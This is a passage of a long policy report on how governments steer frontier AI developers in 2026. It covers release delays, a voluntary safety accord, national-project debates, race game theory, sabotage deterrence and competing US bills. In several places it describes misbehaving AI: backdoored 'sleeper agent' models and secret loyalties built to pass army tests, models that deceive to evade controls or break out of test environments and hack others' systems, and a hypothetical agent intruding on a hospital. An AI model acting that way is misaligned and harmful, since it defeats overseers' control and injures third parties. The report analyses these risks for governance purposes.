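The request to delay GPT-5.6, with officials vetting its early users, made the scheme look less voluntary. The Cairo Review mentions reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access to advanced models and to be consulted continuously about major launches. Even the testing programme's membership was sensitive. The Commerce Department published a page announcing that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in voluntary evaluations, but soon took it down.

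In effect, the government has an informal power to delay releases by the few companies with the most capable models and to choose who gets those models first. A company can legally refuse a request to wait, but refusing could be very expensive. The company knows that officials have recently used an export directive and a supply-chain designation against one of its competitors. It may also want government contracts, or help with chip supplies and electricity.

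US control over AI models falls short of licensing, because a licensing authority can refuse permission permanently and neither June episode involved a permanent refusal. The June order also covers only models that the director of the National Security Agency designates, so most AI products reach the market without federal review. Some companies probably welcome the arrangement, since a government that has tested a model may find it harder to blame the developer later.

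Courts can do little when a company agrees to a government request over the telephone. There may be no order for a judge to review, and the company has already decided not to fight. Anthropic, by contrast, could sue over its designation because Hegseth had signed a letter.

### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

A White House meeting with Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia on 29 September produced a voluntary safety accord. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, including controls inside each company, internal and independent audits, and board scrutiny. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice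 President Vance said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

Independent audits could be a real improvement because outsiders now depend heavily on what developers choose to publish. Their value depends on who appoints the auditors, what they test for, and who reads the results. An auditor whom the company hires and can replace has some reason to be lenient, as Enron's auditor was. The Accord also lets the company decide what to do about a bad report. If a developer promised an audit and then skipped it, the Federal Trade Commission might be able to treat the promise as deceptive, but it would be punishing the developer for a false statement rather than for an unsafe release.

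Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering whether to give the Accord legal force. Trump's executive order of the same day replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The name change gives officials no new authority over the companies.

The administration has also created a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the country's intelligence agencies, and has given it until 31 December to hire outside auditors. A developer would find it harder to pressure auditors hired by the government than auditors it pays itself. But the intelligence agencies are also keen customers of AI developers, which creates a conflict of interest. The Cairo Review mentions that Anthropic engineers work inside the National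 Security Agency on cyber operations against China. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict when it both promoted nuclear power and judged its safety. An intelligence office will also have more difficulty than a civilian regulator in publishing its auditors' findings.

### A request to stop research

In early December, the government's requests reportedly moved from model releases to research. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank payments and private messages, and to restrict further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had already told the government about weaknesses they had found. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said these posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were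 adding safeguards, but they did not announce a pause.

The agency has tried something like this before. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on a cipher device that George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, had tried to patent. It withdrew the order after an outcry. Universities and officials then set up a voluntary system for researchers to send the agency their cryptography papers before publication. Many academics ignored it, and open research later produced much of the encryption people use today.

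Voluntary restraint may work better with two companies than it did with hundreds of academics. A pause of a few weeks could give banks and software makers time to repair a weak system. But the agency also breaks codes, so it may have reasons to keep a weakness secret for longer than the public would like. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who favours careful disclosure, argues against slowing the research because other countries and laboratories may make the same discoveries.

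### Who decided, and who could object?

| Episode | Who decided | Published standard | Reasons given | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excluding Anthropic from defence contracts | The secretary of war | Definitions of supply-chain risk in two statutes | Letters, and a memo that Anthropic saw only after suing | Federal courts |
| Restricting Fable 5 | The commerce secretary | None for this kind of model | A security concern, without details | Very limited under export control law |
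| Choosing "covered" models under the June order | The director of the National Security Agency | None, because the benchmark is classified | None in public | No right that a company can enforce under the order |
| Asking for a pause in cryptography research | The National Security Agency, according to press reports | None | None in public | No known order to challenge |

The designation was the harshest of these measures but also the easiest to challenge. Hegseth had to use a statute with definitions and required findings, so Anthropic could show a judge which steps he had missed. The requests looked friendlier but came with almost no safeguards. Delaying GPT-5.6 may still have been wise, but OpenAI's competitors and customers have no good way to tell.

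Court review has also been slow. Six months passed between the February ban and Judge Lin's final ruling. Anthropic could wait because the March injunction protected most of its business. It had told the court that without an injunction it could lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, and a smaller company might have given in.

### How China steers its developers

China's government has more power over its AI companies than the American government does, but it is more open about how it tests their models. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration. Under a 2024 technical standard, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, many of them political, and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones. These rules enforce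 censorship, but developers can read them, unlike the benchmark that determines whether an American model is "covered".

Besides using filing rules, officials influence private developers by buying AI services, allocating compute, and working through Communist Party channels and partnerships with state-owned companies, according to the Cairo Review. The agency that supervises the largest state-owned companies is pushing them to invest in computing and support AI projects. The current five-year plan provides for the state to buy and lease computing services and to evaluate models. A developer that wants these resources has good reason to follow official priorities, even without an order.

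Beijing mostly controls AI companies without owning them, although state funds have taken 1% stakes with special rights in parts of some large technology firms, including ByteDance. A 2025 law reaffirmed the place of private business in the economy. According to the Cairo Review, the government would likely consider a takeover only in unusual conditions, such as an indispensable company resisting guidance on security or a war over Taiwan threatening the supply of chips. Even then, it would probably start with tighter licensing and more party officials inside the company.

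The Cairo Review also finds no evidence that Chinese AI developers are as deeply involved with their country's military as Anthropic and OpenAI are with the U.S. military. Chinese analysts took the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon as proof that Washington would not let a private company's values override national security. The Fable 5 restriction may help Chinese developers commercially, because a foreign business that has downloaded an open-weight Chinese model does not have to worry that a directive from Washington will switch it off.

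The biggest difference is what a company can do when it disagrees. Chinese law lets companies sue government agencies, but a developer that depends on officials for its licence, chips and customers would take an enormous risk by suing, and it has no grounds to sue over informal guidance from the party. Anthropic challenged the president's ban in court, won an injunction within a month, and went on discussing Mythos with the same government.

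## Would a single government-controlled project be safer or more dangerous?

The number of projects matters as well as who owns them. Anthropic could take the government to court because it was a separate company with its own lawyers and many other customers. If all the frontier developers merged into one national project, no developer would be independent enough to do the same. But the merger would also end the commercial race between American developers, which many people blame for careless releases.

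*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares the two arrangements in detail. Rose Hadshar and colleagues wrote it as a "rough research note" for Forethought, a research organisation that studies how societies might handle very advanced AI. Its arguments are based on incentives rather than data on how such projects perform, because no country has tried both arrangements.

### One project or several

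A single project would not face pressure to beat domestic competitors, which affects even cautious companies. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024 let the company lower its own safeguards if a less careful developer was getting ahead. A single project could set one threshold for stopping and keep to it without falling behind a domestic rival. But regulators could slow several companies at once, and teams within a project may compete with each other. Competition also sometimes encourages caution, since companies publish safety research to look responsible and have a motive to find faults in each other's products. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results.

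The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. If the United States pooled its chips, it might pull further ahead, and a country with a long lead can stop for a while without being overtaken when its models become dangerous. The best time to stop would probably be between human-level AI and superintelligence, when safety research would be most useful. But China might pool its own chips in response, or try to slow the United States by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Bureaucracy might also slow the project. And a president who had justified the project by the need to beat China would find it awkward to stop, even with a long lead.

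The usual argument for a single project is that it would be more secure against theft. One organisation has fewer systems to defend and could call on the government's best protection. But a huge project would also have more staff and more buildings for spies to get into. It would be a very attractive target, and serious attacks might begin before its defences were ready. Forethought concludes that a single project would probably help to keep model weights away from criminals and weaker states, but might not make theft by China any less likely. It sees no reason in principle why the government could not protect several companies just as well, though it admits that its researchers are not security experts.

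A single project could make safety work better or worse. Each developer that builds a dangerous model might make a serious mistake, so having fewer developers reduces that risk. A single project could also give every safety researcher access to the best model and to everyone else's findings. But if its managers chose a bad method, no competitor would be trying a different one, and few outsiders would know enough to notice. The Atomic Energy Commission, which judged the safety of its own bomb tests, is a discouraging precedent.

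Centralisation has a clear advantage in controlling power, because it would move power from a handful of private executives to someone who answers to an elected president. Congress would also have one organisation to watch instead of five. Forethought nevertheless considers concentration of power the main danger. No other Western developer would have comparable systems, or the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing. The project would have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker ones. It would also be closer to the government, because a president can be more deeply involved in one project than in five.

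Good design could reduce this danger. For example, the project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, and Congress could forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But a very powerful project might later ignore these rules or persuade the government to drop them, which would be harder for a company that has to sell its products to survive.

Forethought's best guess is that one Western project would be "probably net bad", because it would concentrate power. It holds this view loosely and thinks the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. The conclusion also depends on its estimate that the risk of losing control of AI is below 10%. Someone who put that risk much higher might accept more concentrated power in return for more careful development, provided a single project would be more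 careful.

Barnett and Scher reject a US national project. They rate the danger of losing control of AI as high under both a national project and lightly regulated companies. They rate the dangers of war and of a harmful regime that nobody can remove as high under a national project and medium under the companies. They rate the project better only on misuse, because it would keep dangerous models away from terrorists. Belfield ranks a national project above private companies on legitimacy, security and safety, but below them on misuse, by which he means misuse by the people who run the project.

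All three analyses are informed judgements, not measurements. They agree that a single national project would make abuse of power more likely, and mostly agree that it would provoke rivals. They disagree about whether it would build safer AI, which is the benefit its supporters most need to show.

Belfield ranks a project shared with American allies first on everything except security and feasibility. He argues that an adversary would have less reason to fear a surprise attack from it, because it would be hard to persuade several governments and companies to join such a plot in secret. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) also looks at joint development by governments, though Forethought describes the work as unfinished and does not plan to continue it.

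### Soldiers who can refuse

Anyone who wants to seize a country illegally needs soldiers to surround the parliament and officials to carry out the decrees, and some of them may refuse. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers held back, and a commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag legislators out. Within hours, the legislators voted to end martial law.

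Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove the protection that comes from needing other people's help to take power. If machines did the work of soldiers and civil servants, a very small group, or even one person, could take power without that help. They think this could happen even in an established democracy, and they identify three factors that would make it more likely.

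The first is AI that is openly loyal to one leader. A president could replace soldiers and officials with systems that obey the president personally, even when the orders are illegal. This is mainly a danger from governments, because companies do not command armies. A chief executive might run a company with no human staff to object, but would still need a way to overpower the state.

Secret loyalties are at least as great a danger at companies as at a government project. Someone who controls a model's training could give it one, so that it passes the army's tests and acts on its real instructions only once it is operating weapons. If models build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. There is some experimental evidence that hidden behaviour can survive ordinary safety training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write safe code when its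 instructions gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Insiders at a national project could plant a secret loyalty with less risk of discovery, because fewer independent experts could examine the model.

Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, designing weapons or planning a political campaign. This could happen in a company or a state, since either can keep its strongest model for its own use. But if several developers were close behind, the advantage would be brief and competitors could warn the public. A single project would give its leaders exclusive access from the start and remove the competitors who might end it.

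The argument combines good historical evidence with a forecast. Coups often fail because troops refuse to follow orders, but no army has yet handed over its work to AI, and armies may never trust machines with all of it. The proposed remedies include auditing models for hidden loyalties, sharing the best systems with several institutions, and buying AI for critical government work from more than one supplier. A single project would rule out using multiple suppliers, at least for frontier systems.

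Another remedy is to build AI that refuses to take part in a coup, but this may conflict with what armed forces want. The D.C. Circuit, for example, counted the restrictions trained into Claude against Anthropic. An army needs equipment that works when an officer gives a lawful order. It also needs soldiers who would refuse to fire on the legislature, and any machines that replaced those soldiers would have to be able to refuse too.

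### When does a project speed up a race?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. They argue that a country would have to avoid three dangers to win. First, if superintelligence would let its owner defeat any other state, other states have good reason to attack before it is finished. Second, an AI able to defeat a superpower's army could also defeat its own makers if they lost control of it. Third, even if they kept control, a government with that much power would no longer need its voters' consent.

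People often describe such a race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off if both stopped. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to stop but will race if it expects the other to. Which description is right depends on how bad a catastrophe would be and how close the two sides are.

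Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) modeled this choice in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. Two states can each race or pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that harms both. The table below is a simpler version with invented scores. A state gets 100 points if it safely builds superintelligence first and none if its rival does. Each state loses either 100 or 400 points in a catastrophe, which can happen only if the winner raced.

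When the United States and China are level, each wins half the time if both race or both pause, and a state that pauses alone always loses. When the United States is well ahead, it wins 90% of the time if both make the same choice, 70% of the time if it pauses while China races, and every time if it races while China pauses. Each cell gives the average American score followed by the average Chinese score, rounded to whole points.

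| | Level; catastrophe costs 100 | Level; catastrophe costs 400 | US ahead; catastrophe costs 100 | US ahead; catastrophe costs 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 90 / 10 | 90 / 10 |
| US races, China pauses | 70 / −15 | 25 / −60 | 70 / −15 | 25 / −60 |
| US pauses, China races | −15 / 70 | −60 / 25 | 66 / 21 | 52 / 8 |
| Both race | 28 / 28 | −18 / −18 | 62 / −7 | 17 / −52 |
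| Stable outcome | Both race | Both pause, or both race | US pauses, China races | Both pause |

An outcome is stable if neither state could do better by changing only its own choice. In the first column, a state that races alone has an 85% chance of gaining 100 points and a 15% chance of losing 100, which averages 70. That is better than the 50 it would get if both paused, so both race and end up with 28 each, which is the prisoner's dilemma.

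If a catastrophe counts as −400 points, racing alone brings a state only 25, so two states that trust each other will both pause. But a state that expects its rival to race will race too, because it would get −18 by racing and −60 by pausing. Katzke and Futerman describe this as a trust dilemma. A government in this position would gain more from inspections than from extra chips, since the main obstacle to pausing is doubt about what the other side is doing.

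In both right-hand columns, the United States has a clear lead, which makes pausing its better choice whatever China does. China still races when the penalty for a catastrophe is only 100 points, because racing gives it some hope of overtaking the United States and pausing would leave it with little chance of winning. When the penalty is 400 points, China pauses too.

A national project can therefore make a pause possible if it turns a close race into a clear lead, and it works best if both governments are very afraid of a catastrophe. If China responds with its own project, the two countries remain level and have only put more chips into the race. The argument therefore depends heavily on how Beijing would react, which is disputed.

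The project's stated purpose also matters. Suppose the loser of a level race could expect 50 points, because the winner would share the benefits and leave it alone. Two states that both paused would then average 75 points, while racing alone would still bring only 70 when a catastrophe subtracts 100, so a pause could hold even in the first column. A government that advertises its project as a bid for dominance makes a pause less likely to hold, because China will expect nothing if it loses.

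These results follow arithmetically from the model's assumptions, and real governments would not know their own scores. The 15% comes from surveys of AI researchers, whose estimates are also guesses. Of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale. The model also assumes that a pause is perfectly safe, which favors pausing. Roussel and colleagues accept that the conditions for a stable moratorium currently look limited, though they think growing fear of AI is improving them.

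### The threat of sabotage

The table gives each state only two choices, but a state could also sabotage its rival's project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the risk of sabotage its main objection to an American Manhattan Project for AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

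In one scenario, the project is a compound in the American desert, full of chips and leading researchers, many of them Chinese citizens. Satellites could see it and missiles could reach it. China would have a reason to stop the project before it finished, because it would fear that the Americans might lose control of their AI, or keep control and use it. Burying the data centres would make them harder to hit, but construction would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total.

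Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that restrained nuclear powers in the Cold War. A government would start by spying on its rival's project. It might then corrupt the training data, or bribe an insider to tamper with the model. Training runs sometimes fail for no obvious reason, so the victim might never be sure anyone had interfered. If covert sabotage failed, the attacker could openly hack the cooling systems or power stations, then bomb the data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

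The hope is that neither side will bid for dominance if it expects the other to ruin the attempt. To keep this standoff from turning into a war, governments would say in advance what would provoke each kind of attack, and would build large data centres far from cities. They would also allow inspections, so a rival could tell a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary chatbot service.

This objection applies to any open bid for dominance, whoever owns the project. A private company close to superintelligence would alarm the Chinese government too. But a government project would make the country's intentions clearer and concentrate chips and researchers in fewer places for an enemy to attack.

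Nuclear history offers mixed evidence on whether states would sabotage or attack a rival's AI project. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, and the United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. American officials also seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, as Hendrycks and colleagues mention, but decided against it, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Attacking a data centre in the United States would be far more dangerous than either, so covert sabotage is much more plausible than a missile strike.

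*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that MAIM works only if both governments believe they face a real risk of attack if they press ahead. A president who thinks China is bluffing, or that superintelligence is a fantasy, will not be deterred. The arrangement would probably be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will make it possible to build advanced AI in smaller, less visible facilities. Even a successful attack might not delay a project for long if its researchers had kept copies of the model elsewhere.

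Barnett and Scher identify a conflict between deterrence and good security. A project would have to be secure enough to keep out terrorists, yet open enough for a rival government to see what it was doing and sabotage it. People who want a national project mostly want it to keep out foreign spies. If it did, China would know less about the project and might assume the worst.

Threats can also provoke the conflict they are meant to prevent. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had AI models play opposing sides in simulated nuclear crises and concluded that credible threats can embolden both sides. When two copies of Claude, whose threats were highly credible, played each other, they began using nuclear weapons on the fourth turn, and the game was over by the seventh. But two copies of Gemini, whose threats were not very credible, used nuclear weapons on the first turn, so the results hardly show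 that bluffing is safer. The results also come from language models, which may not behave like frightened governments.

In fairness to MAIM, an unrestrained race could also lead to war. *Against racing to AGI* accepts this and adds that any delay would give researchers more time to solve the technical problems of controlling AI.

### What could restrain the project from inside

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a centralised AI project less dangerous, but takes no position on whether the government should centralise AI development. Her proposals draw on interviews with experts and on practice in other risky industries. There is evidence that some of these methods work where people already use them, but nobody has tried them on a project to build superintelligence.

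She wants bad news reported quickly. Technical staff would report on their models at fixed intervals, after each large increase in computing, and whenever a model showed a dangerous ability from a set list. Urgent warnings would go straight to the president and the project's leaders through a channel like CRITIC, which the US government set up in 1959 for intelligence about imminent threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Junior staff could also halt a training run on their own authority, just as any worker at a Toyota factory can stop the production line by pulling a cord. A longer halt would need approval from more senior people.

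At several checkpoints, including before training and before anyone used the finished model for research, the technical teams would have to present a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that it is safe to continue. They could continue only if a supermajority of the expert board that Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to create approved. She suggests that the president and Senate choose the board's members as they do those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, where no more than three of the five may belong to one party. A separate team with no part in managing the risk would estimate it at each stage, so that nobody could skew the estimates to justify a decision already made.

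An internal auditor would check that everyone followed the rules, and staff could appeal decisions to a panel through a representative who kept their names secret. A separate office would track China's progress, because the people building the AI would be tempted to exaggerate it. That office would also plan for emergencies, including an attempt by insiders to seize power. The project would limit how far AI could speed up its own research. A national laboratory outside the main project would work on ways to verify an international agreement, in case the government decided to stop.

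Most of these safeguards could work in a secret project. A technician can stop a training run in a classified building as easily as in an open one, and board members and auditors can get security clearances. The verification laboratory could work largely in the open and even cooperate with other countries. Secrecy would mainly weaken the safeguards that depend on outsiders' reactions. A few members of Congress might read an auditor's classified report, but the scientists, journalists and voters who could put pressure on those members would not see it.

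A determined president would be harder to restrain. A training run can be halted only temporarily unless senior managers approve an extension, and the president could choose managers who would refuse. Staff who object could lose the security clearances they need to keep their jobs, just as Oppenheimer lost his after opposing the hydrogen bomb. Inspectors general, who audit federal agencies, have some legal protection, but President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025 without giving Congress the notice the law required. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

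The board would be the hardest internal safeguard to get around, because its approval would be a legal requirement. A president could still appoint loyal members or leave seats empty, so much would depend on how Congress wrote the law. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the board as far as possible to technical safety, and leaves the concentration of power outside the scope of her proposals. Even with an honest board, an AI system that reliably did whatever the president asked might therefore pass every safety case, although it would be ideal for a coup.

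Protection against a president misusing a central project would have to come partly from people the president does not employ. Forethought suggests a compromise in which the project trains the underlying models and tests their safety, but must share versions nearly as good as its best with several private companies. Those companies would have the skill to look for hidden loyalties in the models and a commercial reason to report them. If the project depended on allies for chips, they could provide another check by threatening to withdraw. A president might still try to cut off the companies' access, but would have to do it openly, and the companies could challenge the decision in court.

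## What would new laws and a regulator do?

The main alternative to a government takeover would leave the companies in private hands and divide authority over them among public bodies. Congress would decide what developers must do and what they may not release. A regulator would turn those requirements into detailed rules, evaluators would test the models, and courts would check that the regulator follows the law. The United States already regulates airliners, medicines and nuclear power stations in roughly this way.

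If Congress banned the release of any model that gives an amateur substantial help in making a biological weapon, the regulator would have to define "substantial" in terms an engineer could test, perhaps by comparing how far untrained people get with the model and without it. The regulator would normally publish a draft of the rule and answer serious criticism before making it final. If a model failed the test, its developer could ask a federal court to overturn the decision. The judges would ask whether Congress had given the regulator this power, whether the regulator had followed the required procedure, and whether its reasons fitted the evidence, but they would not repeat the test.

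The effect of a new law would depend heavily on how it is drafted. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, so a vague AI law could leave the regulator with less power than Congress meant to give it. The leading US proposals would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary issued the June directive on Fable 5 and can be fired by the president at will. Such a law would leave the decision with the president's subordinates, but it could set out what they have to find before they stop a model and give the company a better chance of challenging them.

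### What developers already have to do

The EU's AI Act goes further than any other Western law now in force. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The strictest rules cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of these models must notify the European Commission, test the models, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. They don't need permission to release a model, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to make them restrict or withdraw a dangerous model in Europe.

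California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. It applies most heavily to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and issue a report with each new model. They have 15 days to tell the state's emergency services office about a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects whistleblowers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has passed a third law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three laws center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

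Under SB 53, a company writes its own framework and the state can punish it for violating that framework, which gives the company a reason to promise as little as possible. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law and interpreted the framework's wording more narrowly. If a company follows a weak framework and meets its reporting requirements, SB 53 gives California no power to stop it from releasing a model.

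No regulator appears to have fined a frontier developer under the European or Californian law by early December 2026, though the European Commission had held that power for only four months. California is still deciding how to apply its law. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi (2026) expects those decisions to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

### Why the Senate talks stalled

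CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus that developers should write and publish safety frameworks. Members of Congress have had much more trouble agreeing on what a federal law should do to state laws.

In early June, a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act began to circulate in Congress. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, rated it the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would preempt, or override, state AI laws. The country could lose some protections through small differences in wording. Under the state laws, a developer may have to report that a model used deception to evade its controls. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the federal draft left such cases out of its definition of a critical safety incident. Its definition was broader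 in another respect, since it did not require that anyone had come to harm.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It had four cosponsors from both parties and set duties according to the developer's size (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The draft became a bill in seven weeks, which *Congress moves at tech pace* described at the time as quick for Congress. The next stage was slower, and in mid-September Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor.

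Three senators were meanwhile negotiating their own bill: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) relays the terms that Reuters obtained from aides and a lobbyist. Developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

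The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz had already cancelled one committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on his committee, was not one of the three negotiators, and she published a separate plan in October. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the plan's six principles. By December, after the midterm elections, the main proposals in Congress came from other members.

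Preemption of state laws was probably the hardest obstacle. Companies want one national rule instead of fifty, and for many Republicans that was the reason to have a federal law. But the Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, so any bill that overrode the states was going to lose votes it needed. Senators could also wait for a bill they liked better, since there were dozens of AI bills in the two chambers (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The most drastic came on 23 September, when Bernie Sanders unveiled a plan to ban superintelligence permanently and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

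### Three bills in December

The proposals that emerged after the elections would all leave stronger state laws in place. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, compares the three bills, and the table follows its account. A dash means the article reports nothing on that point for that bill.

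| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Two Democrats and a Republican | A Democrat | A Democrat |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Who sets safety standards | The government | The regulator, in deciding what to approve | No binding federal standards |
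| Who can block a release | The commerce secretary | The regulator, by withholding approval | The government |
| Liability | Developers answer for unintended actions their models take against third parties | – | – |
| Limits on the growth of capabilities | CAISI may require them | None | None |
| State laws | Stronger ones survive | Stronger ones survive | Stronger ones survive |
| Start | Emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months | – | – |

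Government evaluators can use classified knowledge about weapons when they test models, and they don't depend on the developer for their next contract. But the government has to hire them at salaries far below what the companies offer. Independent organisations can pay more and hire faster, but, like the auditors under the voluntary Accord, they may be lenient if the developer chooses and pays them. Commenting on an earlier plan for private assessors, the Institute for Security and Technology noted that there are only about five frontier developers, and thought government testing might therefore be both faster and more independent.

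SAFE's liability rule would make developers liable for unintended actions by their AI agents. Suppose a company tells an agent to check the company's network for weaknesses, and the agent breaks into a supplier's network in the process. The supplier has no contract with the agent's developer, and in an ordinary negligence case it would have to show that the developer had been careless, using records it has never seen. SAFE's rule would help the supplier and give every developer a financial reason to prevent such break-ins. It would do less about the worst disasters, such as a pandemic, because no company could pay for the damage.

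SAFE also gives CAISI power over the pace of development. CAISI could make a company set limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them, and enforce those limits. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban AI research carried out entirely by AI. None of the earlier bills dealt directly with recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building its successors.

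According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), SAFE would add civil penalties, incident reports and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Maloy, the Republican sponsor, stressed that Utah and other states could keep their own safeguards, although a few months earlier Republican Senate leaders were negotiating a bill that would have overridden state safeguards.

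### One model under three laws

A hypothetical developer finishes training a model called Heron in March. Heron is much better than its predecessor at breaking into computer networks, and is also very good at AI research. The company wants its researchers to start using Heron immediately and hopes to sell the model to the public in May.

Under SAFE, the company could be in breach before it had finished training Heron, if CAISI had required a limit on the growth of capabilities and Heron had exceeded it. Government evaluators would then test Heron against the government's safety standards before the company's own researchers could use it. If Heron seemed unacceptably dangerous, the commerce secretary could block the release, and the company would presumably add safeguards and try again. If it passed, the company would still decide whether to sell it, when, and at what price. If an agent running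 on Heron later broke into a hospital's records without being told to, the hospital would have a claim against the developer.

Under MONITOR, the company would decide how to train Heron. It could probably also let its researchers use the model in March, because the bill requires approval for release. An independent verification organisation would test Heron, which could not go on sale unless the regulator approved it. If the regulator was still deciding in September, the May launch would be four months late.

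Under the revised FRONTIER Act, an independent organisation would also examine Heron. With no binding federal standard to apply, it would presumably have to judge the model largely by the company's own safety plan. The company could launch in May unless the government stopped it.

If the regulator is slow, MONITOR therefore keeps Heron off the market, even though it might help people who repair hospital software, while FRONTIER allows its release even if it is dangerous. Licensing is the better choice where one bad release could do irreversible damage, for example if the company planned to publish the weights. For a small update to a model already on sale, a power to intervene is probably enough, and requiring approval for every such update would swamp the regulator.

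SAFE's tests before internal use may matter more than any rule about release, because a check made only before public release comes too late to prevent harm while a company is using a model internally. In March, Heron has no customers, but it can already help write its successor, and an agent running inside the company can reach other people's systems over the internet. Jacobs complained that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

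A developer that thought the government had blocked Heron unfairly could sue, but a win might come too late to help much. Anthropic waited six months for a final ruling from the first court in its case against the Pentagon, and a competitor might well release something better than Heron in that much time. Congress could help by giving the courts a deadline and letting judges see classified test results in private.

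### What an 18-month delay would mean

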